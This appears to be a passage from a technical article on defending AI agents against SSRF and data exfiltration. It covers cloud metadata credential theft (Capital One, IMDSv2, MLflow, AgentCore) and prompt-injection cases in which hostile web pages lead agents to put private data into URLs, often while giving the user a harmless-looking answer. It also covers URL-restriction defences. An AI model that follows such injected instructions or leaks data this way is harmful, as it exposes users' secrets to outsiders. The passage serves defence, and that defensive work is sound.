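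OpenAI uses something similar when its software detects that an agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* explains that the system either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to try another way. This safeguard addresses possible data leaks in general, not redirects specifically, but it shows that an agent can continue after a refusal.

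Each redirect returned to the model requires another turn, which adds time and expense. A DOI link with three redirects could require four tool calls to open one article. The model may also copy a long URL incorrectly. An outsider may have written the new URL, so the broker must still check it even if the model decides to follow it.

Asking the user about every redirect would be worse. Shue and colleagues warned that people would start to ignore constant redirect warnings, and OpenAI gives much the same reason for avoiding overly strict lists of sites.

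A reasonable compromise is for the broker to check and follow redirects within the same host and return all others to the agent. It should treat a redirect from HTTP to HTTPS on the same host as staying on the same site, although a strict comparison of scheme, host and port would not. It should refuse a redirect from HTTPS to HTTP, because that removes the encryption.

In the price-comparison example, the agent could then follow a supplier's reorganised pages without interruption. A redirect to another company's server would need the employee's approval, as would a request to any other host missing from the allowlist. The approval should cover only that host, and the broker should stop again if the host redirects the agent elsewhere.

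## Cloud metadata services and stolen credentials

On a cloud machine, a request that slips past the broker's checks can do the most harm at the metadata service, the internal address that supplies the machine's temporary credentials. Stolen credentials can do more harm than the contents of an ordinary internal page because an outsider can often use them from another computer, without exploiting the SSRF flaw again. Tenable obtained credentials this way in Copilot Studio, and so, by most accounts, did the person who took the records of about 100 million Americans from Capital One in 2019.

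### Why cloud machines have a metadata service

A program running in the cloud often needs other services in the same account, such as file storage, and has to prove that it may use them. Without a metadata service, developers have to write a key into the program's code or copy one onto each machine, and anyone who obtains the code or the disk also gets the key. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, explains in its post *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* that its metadata service removed the need for these stored keys by supplying temporary credentials that change frequently.

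The operator gives the machine a role, which is a named set of permissions. A program on the machine gets the role's credentials from the metadata service and attaches them to its requests to other services. Developers rarely write this step themselves. According to AWS's *IMDS credential provider*, a program built with AWS's software development kits first looks for credentials in several other places and, by default, tries the metadata service if it finds none.

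The service has the same link-local address on every machine, and only software running on the machine can reach it. The first version, which AWS now calls IMDSv1, relied on that restriction alone to verify the sender of a request. It answered any GET request, the kind a browser sends to open a page, without a password.

That was reasonable as long as every program on the machine acted only for the machine's owner. A program that fetches a URL supplied by a stranger also acts for the stranger, and the metadata service could not distinguish those requests from the owner's. Tenable gives the example of a reverse proxy, a server that passes visitors' requests on to other servers. If the proxy is misconfigured, a visitor can use it to send a request to the metadata service and get the reply.

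Because the address is the same everywhere, the credentials belong to whichever machine makes the connection. If the price-comparison agent requests the metadata address through a broker on another cloud machine, the broker gets its own role's credentials, not those of the agent's machine. The broker's role may well be more powerful, so the broker has to block that address even if the agent's machine has nothing worth stealing.

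### The Capital One breach

Capital One, an American bank that specialises in credit cards, kept card applications in storage rented from AWS. The main public account of the theft is an FBI agent's sworn statement in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019), which relies heavily on the bank's own logs.

| Date in 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 March | Someone tries to reach the bank's data through a VPN, a service that hides a user's real address |
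| 22 March | Someone uses the credentials of one of the bank's roles to list its storage folders and copy files from them |
| 21 April | Someone lists the folders again and saves the list in a file, which later appears on GitHub |
| 17 July | A stranger emails the bank to report the file |
| 19 July | The bank confirms the theft |
| 29 July | Prosecutors file the complaint against Paige Thompson, who had worked for AWS in 2015 and 2016 |

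The file contained three commands and the names of more than 700 folders. The first command obtained credentials for a role with "WAF" in its name, the second listed the folders, and the third copied their contents. The bank ran the commands and found that they worked.

A web application firewall (WAF) inspects requests to a website and blocks suspicious ones. It has no obvious reason to read card applications, but Krebs on Security (2019), a security news site, reported that the role used by Capital One's WAF could list and read the files in any of the bank's storage folders. According to the complaint, Capital One told the FBI that the role did not ordinarily list folders, which gives some support to the view that it was too broad. The bank could presumably have removed that permission without disrupting anything, or set an alert for its use. The logs recorded the first listing on 22 March,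 but the bank learned of the theft almost four months later, from an outsider.

Capital One estimates that the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Most of the records came from applications made between 2005 and early 2019, and included names, addresses, dates of birth and self-reported income. The outsider also obtained about 140,000 US Social Security numbers, 80,000 linked bank account numbers and a million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers, but no card account numbers or login details. In January 2021 the bank found that the stolen files also contained the Social Security numbers of about 4,700 more people. According to the bank, the government says there is no evidence that anyone used the data for fraud.

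Capital One was one of many victims. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025), Thompson used a script to scan millions of addresses associated with AWS, got credentials from at least 200 entities and took data from at least 30 of them. Thompson also used stolen credentials to create servers in customers' accounts and mine cryptocurrency on them at the customers' expense. Some of the roles evidently had permission to create servers as well as read files.

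### How certain it is that SSRF was involved

The official accounts give only a general description of how the attacker got in. According to the complaint, a misconfigured firewall allowed outside commands to reach one of the bank's servers, which executed them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) describes the same fault at other AWS customers. Neither description of the intrusions mentions SSRF or a metadata service, nor does the Ninth Circuit's summary of the crime.

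The SSRF explanation comes from other sources. Krebs on Security reported in August 2019 that the intruder had used SSRF to make the firewall's server contact the metadata service. AWS largely accepted this. Its chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, wrote to Senator Ron Wyden on 13 August that AWS believed the attacker had used SSRF, according to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*. AWS's statement is strong support because the company was in a good position to know and had a commercial reason not to admit it, although no court has made a finding on the point.

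Schmidt also argued that SSRF "was not the primary factor". He mainly blamed the misconfigured firewall and permissions that were "likely broader than intended", both the bank's responsibility, and argued that an attacker who had got that far could have reached the data in other ways. This argument is harder to assess, and it served AWS's interests. Schmidt added that AWS knew of no other noteworthy SSRF compromises of its customers. If Thompson used the same technique on the other victims, as the indictment's description suggests, dozens of such compromises had already occurred.

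If the server merely forwarded the attacker's web requests, a stricter metadata service could have refused them. But if the attacker could run commands on the server, as the complaint literally describes, they could have met any condition that a legitimate program can meet. Legal documents may use "command" loosely, and the reporting favours the view that the server only forwarded requests.

### The penalty, the settlement and the sentence

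On 6 August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. The regulator cited the bank's failure to establish effective risk assessment before moving major operations to the public cloud, and its failure to correct the deficiencies in time (OCC, 2020). These would have been management failures whether or not the intruder used SSRF.

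Customers sued both Capital One and Amazon. The bank agreed to pay $190 million to settle (MLex, *Capital One, plaintiffs suing over 2019 data breach reach $190 million settlement*, 2022), and a federal judge in Virginia gave final approval in September 2022 (Mealey's, 2022).

In June 2022 a jury convicted Thompson of wire fraud and six counts of computer fraud and abuse. Federal sentencing guidelines recommended 168 to 210 months in prison. The trial judge, Robert Lasnik, instead imposed time served, roughly 100 days, and five years of probation, including three of home detention. Prosecutors appealed, and on 17 March 2025 the Ninth Circuit overturned the sentence by two votes to one, finding that Lasnik had given too much weight to Thompson's personal story and too little to deterrence and the seriousness of the crime.

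In November 2025 Lasnik imposed much the same sentence again. CyberScoop reports that Thompson will serve no more prison time but will spend five years under supervision, three of them confined to home, and must do 250 hours of community service. Thompson must still pay $40.7 million in restitution.

### How IMDSv2 works

The breach started an argument about whether AWS should have protected its customers. Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, asking it to investigate. According to CRN, they claimed that Google had included mandatory protection against SSRF since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017, and that a researcher had publicly demonstrated the danger on AWS in 2014. AWS called the letter baseless. Both sides had a point, because the bank had chosen the role's permissions, but AWS had designed a service that gave that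 role's credentials to anyone who could make the bank's server send it a simple request.

Later in 2019 AWS introduced a second version of the service, IMDSv2. PortSwigger's *‘Belt and suspenders’ protections added to metadata services* notes that it was also meant to help with misconfigured firewalls like Capital One's. A program now needs two kinds of request to get credentials:

1. The program asks the service for a session token. It has to use the PUT method, which software normally uses to store something at an address, and include a header that states how many seconds the token should last.
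2. The service returns the token.
3. The program asks for the credentials with an ordinary GET request and puts the token in another header. It does the same with every later request until the token expires.

A header is a line of extra information that a client sends with a web request. Most features that fetch a URL supplied by a user don't let the user set the headers or the method, so an outsider who controls only the URL can't complete the first step.

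Datadog Security Labs, the research arm of a cloud monitoring company, describes two further protections in IMDSv2. The service does not issue a token if the request contains X-Forwarded-For, a header that many proxies add when they forward a request. It also limits how far the token can travel by setting a "hop limit" of one, by default, on the packet that contains it. Each router lowers this counter by one and discards the packet when it reaches zero, so a misconfigured router or firewall should not forward the token to another machine. The hop limit is also called a TTL, but it is unrelated to the TTL of a DNS answer.

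Each protection covers a different kind of mistake:

| Protection | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| PUT is required | Page fetchers, which send GET, and most webhooks, which send POST | Flaws that let an outsider choose the method |
| A header is required to get a token | Flaws that give an outsider the URL and the method only | Flaws that let an outsider set headers too |
| Later requests need the token | Flaws where an outsider can't read the first reply and use it in a second request | Flaws that allow a full exchange of requests and replies |
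| X-Forwarded-For is refused | Misconfigured proxies that add this header | Proxies that don't add it |
| The hop limit is one | Network devices that would pass the token to another machine | Programs on the machine itself |

IMDSv2 also limits the damage from redirects and DNS rebinding. Both change where a request goes, but they don't turn a GET into a PUT with the right header. The metadata service can therefore refuse the request even if the broker misses a redirect or looks up a name twice. IMDSv2 is a good second layer because it can work even when nobody has found the fault in the broker.

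IMDSv2 only helps if the operator turns the first version off. A machine that accepts both versions still answers a plain GET request, so the same attack works even though the owner may believe the upgrade has stopped it. Datadog Security Labs describes customers as slow to adopt IMDSv2. Requiring it breaks programs that support only the first version, which gives busy teams a reason to put off the change.

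### The headers that Google and Microsoft require

Google and Microsoft use a simpler check. Google's metadata service requires the fixed header "Metadata-Flavor: Google" on the request, and Microsoft's requires "Metadata: true". A legitimate program needs only one request because it doesn't have to fetch a token first.

The fixed header and IMDSv2 protect equally well against an attacker who controls only the URL. If a flaw also lets the attacker add a header, that is enough to get past Google's check, because the header's value is public and never changes. On AWS, the attacker would also have to send a PUT request, read the token in the reply and copy it into another request. PowerWAF, which sells a web traffic filter, lists the injection of these fixed headers among the attacks it detects.

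IMDSv2 is therefore the stronger design, but a weaker check that applies to everyone may protect more machines than a stronger one that customers have to turn on. If the senators' dates are right, Google's customers had mandatory protection six years before the Capital One breach, whether or not they knew about SSRF. The developers of MCP's software kits faced the same choice with DNS rebinding protection and eventually turned it on by default.

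### MLflow in 2026

Attackers were still stealing credentials this way in 2026. MLflow, an open-source program for managing machine-learning models, is downloaded more than 60 million times a month. Its users can set up webhooks that send notifications about their models. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-2393* describes a flaw in MLflow before version 3.9.0. The program sent these notifications to any address without checking it. An attacker needed an account to exploit the flaw.

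MLflow's developers then added incomplete SSRF protection in version 3.10.0. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), a function for testing webhooks checked only the original URL. The code that sent the request followed redirects without checking them, and it looked up the host name again instead of reusing the address that had passed the check. LangChain had fixed the same two faults in its own code a few months earlier. The MLflow function also returned the reply's status and contents to the caller, so an attacker could read them. Version 3.15.0 fixed the vulnerability.

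The second flaw was more dangerous than the first because the attacker no longer needed an account. SecurityWeek reports that it has a severity score of 9.3 and that MLflow's server exposes its webhook functions without a login by default. The security company watchTowr found attackers using the flaw to reach metadata services and steal cloud credentials. MITRE's record of the flaw links to its entry in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

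A webhook normally sends a POST request, and neither a POST nor a GET will obtain a token from IMDSv2. If attackers were getting credentials through MLflow on AWS, some of the victims' machines were probably still accepting IMDSv1, seven years after AWS had introduced IMDSv2. The role assigned to a server that manages models may also be valuable to attackers, since the server often needs access to the storage where a company keeps its models.

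### When the agent can write the whole request

IMDSv2 works because an outsider usually controls little more than a URL. Whether that holds for an agent depends on its tools.

If the price-comparison agent's only tool takes a URL and fetches the page, the agent is limited in the same way as a profile-picture feature. A hostile review might cause the model to request the metadata address, but the tool would send a plain GET, which IMDSv2 would reject.

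Some agents have a more general tool that accepts an HTTP method and headers, because many web services require them. Coding agents can usually run programs as well. Such an agent can make the same requests as any legitimate program on the machine, in the right order and with the right headers. It can also read each reply before writing the next request, which many SSRF attacks cannot do. An ordinary script may do all this without anyone intending an attack. If the agent writes a program with an AWS SDK and gives it no credentials, the SDK will by default try to get them from the metadata service.

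The token check can't help here because it tests whether a request looks like it comes from a real program, and the agent's request does. The operator would do better to block the agent's route to the metadata service or make sure the role's credentials don't give access to anything useful.

The operator has to block the route on the agent's own machine or in the cloud account's settings, because a request to a link-local address does not cross the company's network and never reaches a broker elsewhere. A firewall rule on the machine can work, but an agent with administrator rights could remove it. Turning the service off in the account's settings is safer because the agent has no permission to change them. The operator can also run the agent's code in a separate environment that has no metadata service.

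Removing the role's permissions is often easier. The price-comparison agent visits public websites and reads a spreadsheet. It never needs to create a server or open the company's cloud storage, so its machine can do without a role. The metadata service could then return settings but no credentials. An agent that manages cloud systems does need permissions. Its operator can limit them to the actions and folders that the task requires, or keep the credentials in the broker, as a later section explains. Capital One's experience suggests checking the logs for permissions a role never uses.

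Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Targeting Credentials or Instance Metadata* describes a detection rule that raises an alert when a prompt appears to target credentials or metadata. Elastic, which makes software for searching and analysing logs, warns that ordinary discussion of the metadata service can also trigger the rule. It advises operators of agents that run code to require session tokens and to give the role as few permissions as possible. Limiting permissions does more for such an agent, but requiring tokens is still worthwhile because the same machine may run other tools that accept only a URL.

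### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AWS has encountered this problem in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its own product for running agents. AgentCore runs each agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine meant to isolate it from other customers' agents. The microVM has its own metadata service, MMDS, which supplies the credentials of the agent's role much as the service on a full-sized machine does.

In 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published several weaknesses in AgentCore. In one of them, according to zabuqasem's summary in *Cracks in the Bedrock*, the metadata service did not enforce session tokens, so a standard SSRF flaw in an agent's tools could have exposed the role's credentials. AWS had introduced tokens on its ordinary machines in 2019 to prevent this. Like Microsoft when it repaired its AI products, AWS had fixed a flaw in one place and left it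 open in another.

AWS responded by moving AgentCore to a second version of the service, MMDSv2, which uses sessions. Trend Micro's *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore Runtime*, a rule in a tool that checks cloud settings, tells operators to make sure their agents' environments require it. Operators with older agents should therefore check the setting rather than assume AWS has changed it.

AgentCore includes a Code Interpreter, which runs programs that an agent writes. Unit 42 also found that a default policy let an agent use every code interpreter in the customer's account. An attacker who took control of one agent could look for an interpreter with a more powerful role and run code there. Session tokens would not prevent this, because the code would run in the environment that has the role. The operator has to narrow the policy so that each agent can use only the interpreters it needs.

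The security company BeyondTrust reports in *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* that one permission in AWS's access system was enough to read the credentials of any AgentCore role. Someone with that permission doesn't need to persuade the agent to do anything, so the model's caution and any prompt filters make no difference. In practice, the permission gives access to whatever the agent's role can do, though operators may think it only lets someone use the agent.

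Unit 42's third finding was that programs could still make DNS lookups in a Code Interpreter mode that AWS had described as completely isolated, with no access to outside networks. Because each lookup can reach the domain owner's name server, a program can use lookups to exchange small amounts of data with an outsider. According to haitmg.pl, a security practitioner's blog, programs in this mode could also reach S3, AWS's storage service.

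AWS assigned no CVE number to the DNS finding, on the grounds that the service was behaving as documented. It recommended that customers who need stronger isolation run the interpreter inside their own private network and filter its DNS lookups. This works for customers who know about the recommendation, but an operator who had read "no external network access" would reasonably have treated the sandbox as safe for code that might handle credentials. Before relying on a sandbox to block network traffic, an operator should test it with DNS and storage traffic as well as web requests.

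### Credentials attached to a request

An attacker can also steal a credential without using the metadata service. Many servers add a password or access token to each request they send so that the receiving service will accept it. If an attacker can choose the destination, the server may send the credential to the attacker's own machine.

In this kind of theft, the credential is in the request, and the outsider owns the machine that receives it. Even a blind SSRF flaw is therefore enough, whereas stealing from a metadata service, as at Capital One, requires seeing the reply. Blocking internal addresses doesn't prevent this theft, because the outsider's machine has an ordinary public address.

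The flaw in Microsoft's Azure MCP Server Tools, CVE-2026-26118, may be an example. These tools let an agent work with services in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, so the server needs credentials of its own. According to Microsoft's one-sentence summary, reproduced in GCVE (2026), SSRF in the server let an authorised attacker gain higher privileges over a network. The assessment attached to the record lists no known exploitation but rates the technical impact as total.

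It is unclear from that summary how the attacker gained the privileges. The attacker could have used the server to reach an internal service, or received the server's own credential in an outgoing request. The second seems more likely, because Blueinfy describes the server as sending requests to endpoints that the attacker controlled, and those requests would reveal little unless they carried something valuable. Still, this is an inference from two short descriptions, and it would be wrong to cite the case as a confirmed token theft.

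As with the supplier's password, the server should send an Azure token only to the hosts it is meant for. The token should also have few permissions, in case the server sends it to the wrong host. If a server uses one powerful identity for every request, a mistake in a single tool can expose everything that identity can access.

Microsoft's advisory *CVE-2026-26118 Azure MCP Server Tools Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* states that customers must act to resolve the flaw. They need version 1.0.2 of the older release or 2.0.0-beta.17 of the newer one. Updating stops further forged requests but doesn't cancel a credential that has already leaked. Temporary tokens expire by themselves, but an attacker may have already used one to create a longer-lasting account, so an operator who ran an affected version should also review the identity's past activity.

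## Data that leaves inside a permitted request

Defences against SSRF mostly keep a server's requests away from internal addresses. An agent that holds private data creates a different risk, because it can send that data to an ordinary public website. A website's owner receives the full URL of every page a visitor requests, and whoever writes the URL can put information in it.

Suppose a supplier hides instructions on its product page for the price-comparison agent to request a second page and include in the URL the prices the company now pays. The model can do this because the spreadsheet is in its context. The request passes every check described so far, since the supplier's host is on the allowlist, its address is public, and it doesn't redirect. The broker connects, and the supplier reads the prices in its server log.

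The supplier doesn't need the agent to see a reply. The second page doesn't have to exist, because the server can log a request that ends in an error. HTTPS doesn't prevent the leak, because the supplier is at the other end of the encrypted connection. Restricting the agent to GET requests keeps it from obtaining a token from AWS's metadata service, but it doesn't help here because the URL in a GET request can carry data.

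OWASP's *Sensitive data does not get sent in the URL*, a rule for ordinary websites, tells developers to put such data in the body or headers of a request, because URLs are saved in the browser's history and in the logs of the server and any proxies along the way. A broker is one of those proxies, so its log may contain the leaked prices, and the operator should limit who can read it.

### Three conditions for a leak

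*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The price-comparison agent has all three, because it can read the spreadsheet, reads the suppliers' pages and has a tool that fetches URLs. An operator can prevent this kind of theft by removing any one of them.

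Willison considers the route out generally the easiest to remove, but for the price-comparison agent it may be easier to remove the private data. The agent can collect the suppliers' prices without knowing what the company pays, so it could write those prices to a file and leave the comparison to a spreadsheet formula. This wouldn't work for an assistant that answers email, because private and hostile messages arrive in the same inbox.

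OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses a similar idea from older security work. An attacker needs a "source", a way to influence the system, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. OpenAI reports that most attacks on ChatGPT try to make it send secrets from a conversation to a third party, and that most of those it knows of fail because the model refuses. OpenAI might not know of attacks that succeeded unnoticed.

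Such leaks were still turning up in major products in 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* that the software company Atlassian fixed a flaw that let a single crafted link make its Rovo assistant leak company data.

### The Silent Egress experiment

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, February 2026) measured how often a hostile page could make an agent send out private data. The team, from eBay, built a small agent and ran everything on its own machines. The user always asked the agent to summarise a page. The software fetched the page and put its title, description and text into the model's context, along with some invented secrets. The page contained instructions to send those secrets to the team's server, which recorded what arrived.

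The researchers varied where on the page the instructions appeared, whether the link led to the page directly or through redirects, and how the agent was supposed to send the data. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs in total. At least one request reached the team's server in 423 of them (88%). No requests reached it in 120 further runs with harmless pages, so the instructions caused the requests, rather than some habit of the model.

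In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's answer to its user looked harmless, so a user, or a filter that inspects only the answer, would have missed nearly all of them. Lan and colleagues conclude that safety tests for agents should measure network traffic as well as text.

The team then tested defences on one of the combinations, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Runs in which the model tried to send data | Runs in which a request reached the outsider |
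|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Stricter system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Delimiter tags | 100% | 100% |
| Stricter prompt and tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| "Redirect detection" | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0% | 0% |

The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions to the model. The stricter one told the model to obey only the user and to treat web content as data. The delimiter tags marked the start and end of the web content and labelled it untrusted. The tags changed nothing on their own. Combining them with the stricter prompt seems to have helped a little, but the difference of 17 runs against 20 could easily be chance.

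With the allowlist in place, the model still tried to send the data every time. The request failed because ordinary code refused it, which is the experiment's best argument for a broker.

The results for the two content filters are harder to interpret. The filters inspected a request only after the model had written it, so they should not have affected how often the model tried. Yet attempts fell to 23.3% with one filter and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model reworded or avoided the values the filters looked for, but they don't explain how it could have known about the filters. Without that explanation, these rows are weak evidence that content filters work.

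### What the experiment did not test

The team acknowledges that the conditions favoured the attacker. The model, qwen2.5:7b, is a small one that Alibaba released in 2024 and is far weaker than the models companies now use for agents. The secrets were directly in its context, and its normal system prompt explained only how to call tools. The 88% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a current product would leak secrets. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably, but didn't test any.

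Any working allowlist would have blocked the hostile domain, because it was not on the list. A harder test would have used a hostile page on an approved domain, such as one run by the supplier who wants to see the company's prices.

The defence called "redirect detection" blocked bare IP addresses, certain domain endings and URL paths that contained words such as "steal". An outsider could avoid most of these rules by choosing an ordinary-looking address. The name is misleading because the defence did not follow redirects, and there were none in this part of the experiment. The paper's advice to analyse chains of redirects is sound, as the Copilot Studio case shows, but the experiment doesn't test it.

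The allowlist also admitted a host whose name marked it as internal to the company. This is reasonable for preventing leaks, because the data stays with the company, but a defence against SSRF would refuse the same host. An operator who copies an allowlist designed to prevent one of these problems may therefore create the other. The price-comparison agent should reach neither the stock database nor a stranger's server, so its broker needs rules against both SSRF and leaks.

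### How far better instructions help

*The Framing Gap* (August 2026) tested a confidentiality policy in the model's instructions. A policy that forbade disclosure "in any form" reduced the leak rate from 31.9% to zero. When the policy listed specific forbidden behaviours without that general clause, the rate rose to 48.8%. An operator could easily choose the worse policy, because a detailed list looks more thorough.

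The same study found that one model leaked data in up to 100% of trials through its API, the interface for developers, but in none of 48 valid trials in the ChatGPT product. The researchers couldn't see inside the product and don't explain the difference. The protection might have come from the product's instructions, its URL checks or something else. Developers who build an agent on an API should not assume that it has the protections of the company's consumer app.

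A separate detector for injected instructions caught every variant in the study without a false alarm. OpenAI, however, reports that detectors usually miss the more developed attacks, which resemble a plausible email from a colleague more than a command. It considers recognising such an attack as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. Both findings can be true, because the study tested its own set of variants and real attackers can keep changing theirs.

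### Approved sites that accept data from strangers

An allowlist of domains limits who receives a request, but many popular domains let anyone collect data there. Willison describes several cases from 2025 and 2026:

| Product | Approved destination | Why it was unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman, an email program | Google's document site | Anyone can create a form there that stores what it receives |
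| Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work | Anthropic's own API | An outsider could have files uploaded to the outsider's account |
| Antigravity, Google's coding tool | A site for testing web requests | Anyone can use it to record incoming requests |
| Salesforce's Agentforce | A domain that had once been trusted | Its registration had expired, so researchers bought it |

None of these destinations would look suspicious to a person reviewing the allowlist. For Superhuman and Claude Cowork, the domain belonged to a reputable company, but the outsider could also receive data there. A list of hosts can't distinguish a company's own account on a large service from a stranger's, though a broker that also checks the path or account sometimes can. The Salesforce case shows that somebody has to remove a domain from the allowlist when its owner lets it lapse.

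Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the security startup AIR had found that an approved server could pass data from Vercel Sandbox, which runs code in isolation, to an unapproved server.

### OpenAI's rule for exact URLs

OpenAI's earlier link checks relied partly on the site's reputation, and Tenable exploited this reliance through Bing's result links. In 2025 OpenAI also restricted ChatGPT to opening URLs exactly as given. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, Zvika Babo of the security company Radware found a way around this restriction. A hostile email could supply a set of ready-made addresses, and ChatGPT could reveal private data through which ones it opened. Babo reported the flaw in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December.

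On 28 January 2026, OpenAI explained a stricter rule. ChatGPT may load a URL automatically only if an independent crawler has already recorded that exact URL on the public web. The crawler follows links from page to page, as a search engine's does, and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Any URL it has recorded therefore existed independently of the user's conversation and is much less likely to contain that user's secrets.

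The software compares the URL with the crawler's records just before the agent retrieves it:

1. **The URL matches.** The agent loads the page or image without asking anyone.
2. **The URL doesn't match.** The system treats it as unverified. It either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user, who can then decide whether to open the link.

According to the warning, the link may contain information from the conversation. Embrace The Red adds that ChatGPT also seems to accept any URL the user types into the chat. This exception is sensible because the user chose the address without influence from a hostile page.

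In the price-comparison example, the crawler has probably recorded the supplier's public page for large boxes, so the agent can open it. If the model adds the company's current price to that URL, the crawler has almost certainly never seen the new URL, and the check rejects it. A domain allowlist would let the request through because the host is the same.

The rule also blocks some harmless pages. A price list that the supplier posted this morning may not be in the index yet. A search on the supplier's site for a particular size of box can produce a URL that nobody has requested before. A crawler can't see the trade prices behind the supplier's login. The employee would get a warning each time and might start to click through the warnings.

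Few companies have a web crawler of OpenAI's size, but an operator with a short list of sites can do something similar. A separate program that never has access to the spreadsheet could crawl the suppliers' sites each morning and record the URLs it finds. The broker would then let the agent open only those URLs.

### What the rule does not promise

OpenAI claims only that the rule stops the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the URL itself when it fetches something. A user who dismisses the warning can still send the data. The company doesn't promise that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions, that a site won't try to manipulate the user, or that browsing is safe in general. A hostile review on a page that the crawler has recorded still reaches the model, and could cause it to report the wrong supplier as cheapest.

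Even the single guarantee has a gap, because an agent can reveal a little by choosing among addresses that are all public, as Johann Rehberger points out. Someone who owns several indexed pages can see which ones the agent opened, and a hostile instruction can make that choice depend on private data. OpenAI acknowledges this in its paper on the rule, according to Embrace The Red. The method leaks data more slowly than putting it in a URL, so it is a poor way to steal a whole spreadsheet. But it may be enough for a small secret, such as whether the company pays a supplier's rival less, which that supplier would benefit from knowing.

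Rehberger suggests caching each reply for a few minutes, or blocking an agent from visiting the same URL twice in one session. Either change would slow the leak but not stop it. A broker can apply both with little overhead, and caching also saves a download when the agent returns to a page.

Rehberger also worries that some of OpenAI's own developers may leave the check out of new features because they don't know about it. The first version of OpenAI's link check was similarly missing from its Mac and iPhone apps. By March 2026, OpenAI listed several places that used the new mechanism, including page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks. In these places, the mechanism can show the user the information that would be sent out.

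### Anthropic's ban on URLs the model has written

According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*, Claude may not construct URLs for this tool and can fetch only those that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or a search result. This rule doesn't require an index. If a hostile page tells Claude to add private data to a URL, the resulting URL is new and the tool refuses it.

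The user's message can contain hostile text. Willison noted in September 2025 that developers often paste outside material, such as a customer's email, into what the software treats as the user's message. An address in that email then counts as one the user supplied.

The original rule also let Claude follow links on pages the tool had already fetched, which left a larger gap. In July 2026, Willison (2026) described how Ayush Paul built a site that exploited this. Claude's choice of links revealed the user's name, home city and employer, even though Claude wrote no URL of its own. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages. Paul's result also shows that Rehberger's concern about choices applies in practice, although the attack could have worked under OpenAI's rule only if the crawler had already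 recorded the site's pages.

Anthropic's fix has a cost for ordinary work. The price-comparison agent could no longer go from a supplier's catalogue to a product page by following the link, and would have to find that page through a search. The rules lead to different results for the same requests:

| The agent requests | Domain allowlist | OpenAI's rule | Anthropic's rule after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
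| A supplier's product page, found by search | Loads | Loads if the crawler has recorded it | Loads |
| The same URL with the company's price added | Loads | Stops or warns the user | Stops |
| A new page linked from the supplier's catalogue | Loads | Stops or warns the user | Stops unless the URL has appeared elsewhere |
| A stranger's public page, found by search | Stops | Loads if the crawler has recorded it | Loads |

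An operator can combine an allowlist with either of the other rules. The allowlist blocks requests to unapproved sites, and the stricter check on URLs limits what data can reach the approved ones. Anthropic's documentation offers a list of permitted domains and a cap on the number of fetches for this purpose. There is no cap by default, so a developer worried about slow leaks should set one. The same page warns that some risk remains and recommends using the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive.

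Lan and colleagues propose going further by tracking where everything in a request came from. The software would label all text from the web as tainted, along with any tool call that text influenced. It could then block the tainted call, ask the user or record the event. It is hard to tell what influenced a model's output, though, because the model reads everything in its context together. The team didn't build or test this system.

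### Reading stored copies instead of live pages

An agent can't reveal anything to a website's owner by opening a page if it reads a copy that somebody else made earlier. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limits browsing to such cached copies, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The page's owner doesn't learn that anyone opened the copy, so the choice of page can't leak information either. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the mode in February for businesses, schools and healthcare organisations, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June.

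In exchange, users of Lockdown Mode lose Deep Research and ChatGPT's agent mode, and face limits on images and file downloads. Stored pages can also be out of date, so they are nearly useless for finding this week's cheapest cardboard. A company might still use Lockdown Mode for staff who handle sensitive documents and seldom need current web pages.

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* states that, even with these restrictions, the mode doesn't guarantee that data can't leave. Data may still leave through apps connected to ChatGPT, and the mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Hostile text in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong.

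### Link previews

An agent can cause a request without fetching anything itself. When somebody posts a link in a chat service such as Slack or Discord, the service often fetches the page to show its title and a picture. Mysk's *Link Previews* (2020) describes apps that use an outside server for this, so that neither the sender nor the recipient has to open the link. If an agent posts a URL that contains private data, the service's request for the preview sends the data to the site's owner before anyone clicks. Willison drew attention to the risk in August 2024, citing Rehberger's work.

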